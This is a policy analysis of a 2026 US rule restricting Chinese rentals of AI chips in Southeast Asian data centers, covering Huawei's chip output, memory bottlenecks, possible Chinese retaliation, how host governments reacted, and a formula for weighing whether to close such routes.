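Nvidia probably loses little in the near term, because Korea JoongAng Daily reports that demand from large American technology companies remains strong. The owners of Southeast Asian data centers and their lenders lose more. Garcia Herrero counts $48 billion of syndicated loans (loans shared among several banks) to these data centers since 2023. She estimates that 32 percent of operating capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China through its owners or tenants. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63 percent.

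Supporters of controls reply that the same rentals help Chinese developers catch up with American ones and take their customers. The lost sales are still small. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. But a developer's revenue can grow long after it has trained its model, so today's rentals may eventually cost American companies more than current sales suggest.

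### Could Chinese chips fill the gap?

The most serious worry is that users will move to hardware that US controls don't reach. That risk depends on how many chips China can make. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Measured in H100 equivalents, Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the extremes of the estimate.

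The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another beside the processor. It supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before US export controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, and China's own producers are only beginning to make it in quantity. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 shows how much Huawei depends on other sources:

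| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that isn't HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would reach only 11 percent of Nvidia's. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reaches a similar result even though it assumes that Huawei makes more chips, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. It puts Huawei's output at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

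Comparing Huawei's output with Nvidia's understates Huawei's capacity as a substitute, because former renters need to replace only about a million H100e, and Huawei will make nearly that much this year. But as long as memory limits production, extra demand from former renters will mostly raise prices and lengthen waiting lists. The rule will therefore probably move little computing power to Chinese chips in total over the next year or two, even if particular companies switch completely.

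The longer term is less reassuring. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. Chinese developers forced onto Huawei's chips would also find faults in its software and help fix them, making the chips more useful to other users. Some of this would happen anyway, since Beijing was promoting domestic chips well before the November rule, so the rule should be blamed only for speeding it up.

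The shortage also limits how many chips Huawei can sell abroad. In September 2026 Malaysia was considering Huawei's Ascend 910C for a government AI project worth $494 million (Wang, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*). If Malaysia spent the whole budget on chips at $20,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumes for the newer 950DT, it would get about 25,000, less than 2 percent of Huawei's production this year. Malaysia was considering the chips two months before the November rule, so the rule can't have caused its interest.

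### How far Chinese developers train on domestic chips

The strongest claim so far comes from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, which says it trained LongCat 2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimate that training took about 10^25 operations, because the model uses only about 48 billion of its parameters at a time. They calculate that the final run would have lasted around 33 days and find Meituan's account plausible, though nobody can verify it independently. The finished model is competent but weaker than the leading ones.

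The evidence is less clear for DeepSeek, which reportedly used Huawei chips for some of the training of its V4 model but may not have used them for pretraining, the most demanding stage. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek had earlier tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, failed to complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and returned to Nvidia chips. DeepSeek is now training V5 on Huawei chips, according to people cited by Hindustan Times. If that succeeds, it will be much better evidence than LongCat that domestic chips can produce a leading model.

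Tech Buzz China and Cunningham also estimate that Nvidia's GB300 has about five times the raw computing speed of Huawei's 950DT but gets eight to ten times as much training done, because Huawei's large clusters lose more time to communication and failures. Per unit of raw computing power, Huawei's chip therefore does only about 50 to 60 percent as much training as Nvidia's, a quality factor, q, of 0.5 to 0.6. For inference, the GB300 is only about three times as fast, so q is around 1.6. Former renters could move their chatbots to Huawei chips fairly easily, but would lose a lot of performance by moving their training.

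For example, by one estimate, 50,000 of Huawei's 950DTs could pretrain a model like Kimi K3 in about 49 days, compared with five days for the same number of GB300s. The final run may be a fifth or less of all the computing a new model requires, so the developer would need the cluster for much of a year. These figures are modeled rather than measured, and Huawei planned to release the 950DT only in late 2026.

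### Retaliation

China has already retaliated against a rule meant to close a route. On September 29, 2025, BIS extended its trade blacklists to any company that is at least half owned by listed companies. Until then, a blacklisted company could often keep buying through a subsidiary that wasn't on the list. Tan writes that China responded with sweeping export restrictions on rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets, though it was also responding to US tariffs. China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, which the American defense industry depends on.

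President Trump then announced an extra 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods and export limits on critical software. China's commerce ministry called its own measures defensive and said that export controls were not a ban (Головне в Україні's *Китай закликає США відмовитися від тарифних погроз і повернутися до переговорів*, relaying Bloomberg). The two governments later negotiated a truce, and BIS suspended its ownership rule for a year (Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025)), about six weeks after the rule took effect.

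A regulator should consider how long a new control is likely to last. A rule that would stop a lot of activity over five years achieves very little if the government trades it away after two months.

The November 2026 rule faces the same danger. On November 17 China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The trade truce is due to end on January 10, 2027, more than a month before existing rentals need licences. The United States could easily end up negotiating over the rule before it has cut off any tenants.

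### How the host countries reacted

Southeast Asian governments responded cautiously. Malaysia's second finance minister said "We will comply", and his government began talks with Washington (The Straits Times, *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*). Singapore agreed with BIS to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology (CNA, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*). Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and was open to technical talks (CNA, *US AI chip export curbs*).

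These countries have a lot to lose from a dispute with Washington. Data centers and cloud services made up more than a third of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. The United States was its largest foreign investor, with about RM60 billion compared with RM38 billion from China, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. The rule's direct economic damage also looks modest. In the worst case considered by CIMB, a Malaysian bank, the rule would lower the country's 2027 growth by 0.19 percentage points.

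The rule may also move some business to companies the United States can supervise more easily, because it exempts American-owned operators but not local companies such as Singtel. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*, the regional head of the American operator Digital Realty said her company might have an advantage.

Malaysia's new disclosure rules will cover only chips subject to US export controls, so a data center that switches to other chips won't have to declare them. If Malaysia treats Huawei's chips as outside those controls, a switch to them would leave both the Malaysian and US governments with less information. Malaysia could avoid this by requiring data centers to declare all AI chips.

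### A decision rule

To decide whether to close a route, a regulator can estimate what would happen to the activity on it. Some would stop (S), some would move to a layer with more oversight (U), and some would move to one with less (D). If each unit of activity does one unit of harm while the route is open, then:

net reduction in harm = S + U × (1 − harm per unit with more oversight) − D × (harm per unit with less oversight − 1)

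If the result is negative, the regulator should leave the route open. In these examples, all the numbers are assumptions, and a unit that moves to more oversight does 0.6 units of harm:

| Route closed | S | U | D | Harm per unit with less oversight | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals abroad that nobody monitors | 60 | 15 | 25 | 1.2 | 61 |
| The same rentals, closely monitored | 60 | 15 | 25 | 4 | −9 |
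| API use that open models can replace | 10 | 0 | 90 | 1.5 | −35 |

The first two rows differ only in how well someone monitors the route while it is open. In the second row, monitoring prevents most of the harm, so each user who disappears from view does four times as much harm as before. The foreign rentals of 2026 were closer to the first row. In the third row, most users can switch to an open-weight model, so closing the route hides much more activity than it stops.

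These values suit a regulator that wants to prevent misuse. If the aim is instead to deny computing power, a customer's move to a monitored cloud reduces harm very little unless the government actually cuts the customer off or limits what the customer can do.

The formula leaves out retaliation and lost revenue, which the regulator has to weigh against the result. A net reduction of 61 units may justify a trade dispute, while a reduction of 5 probably doesn't. The regulator should also compare closing the route with licensing it under supervision, since a licence may keep most of U while pushing fewer users into D.

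Garcia Herrero lists early signs that could help estimate the three quantities for the November rule, including cancelled leases, chip rental prices, Malaysia's server imports and US licence approvals for Chinese tenants. Licence approvals would show how much computing has come under closer supervision. Cancelled leases are harder to interpret. Moonshot's abandoned deal in Indonesia counts towards S if the company trains less as a result, U if it rents from a supervised American cloud under its own name, and D if it turns to Huawei or a front company.
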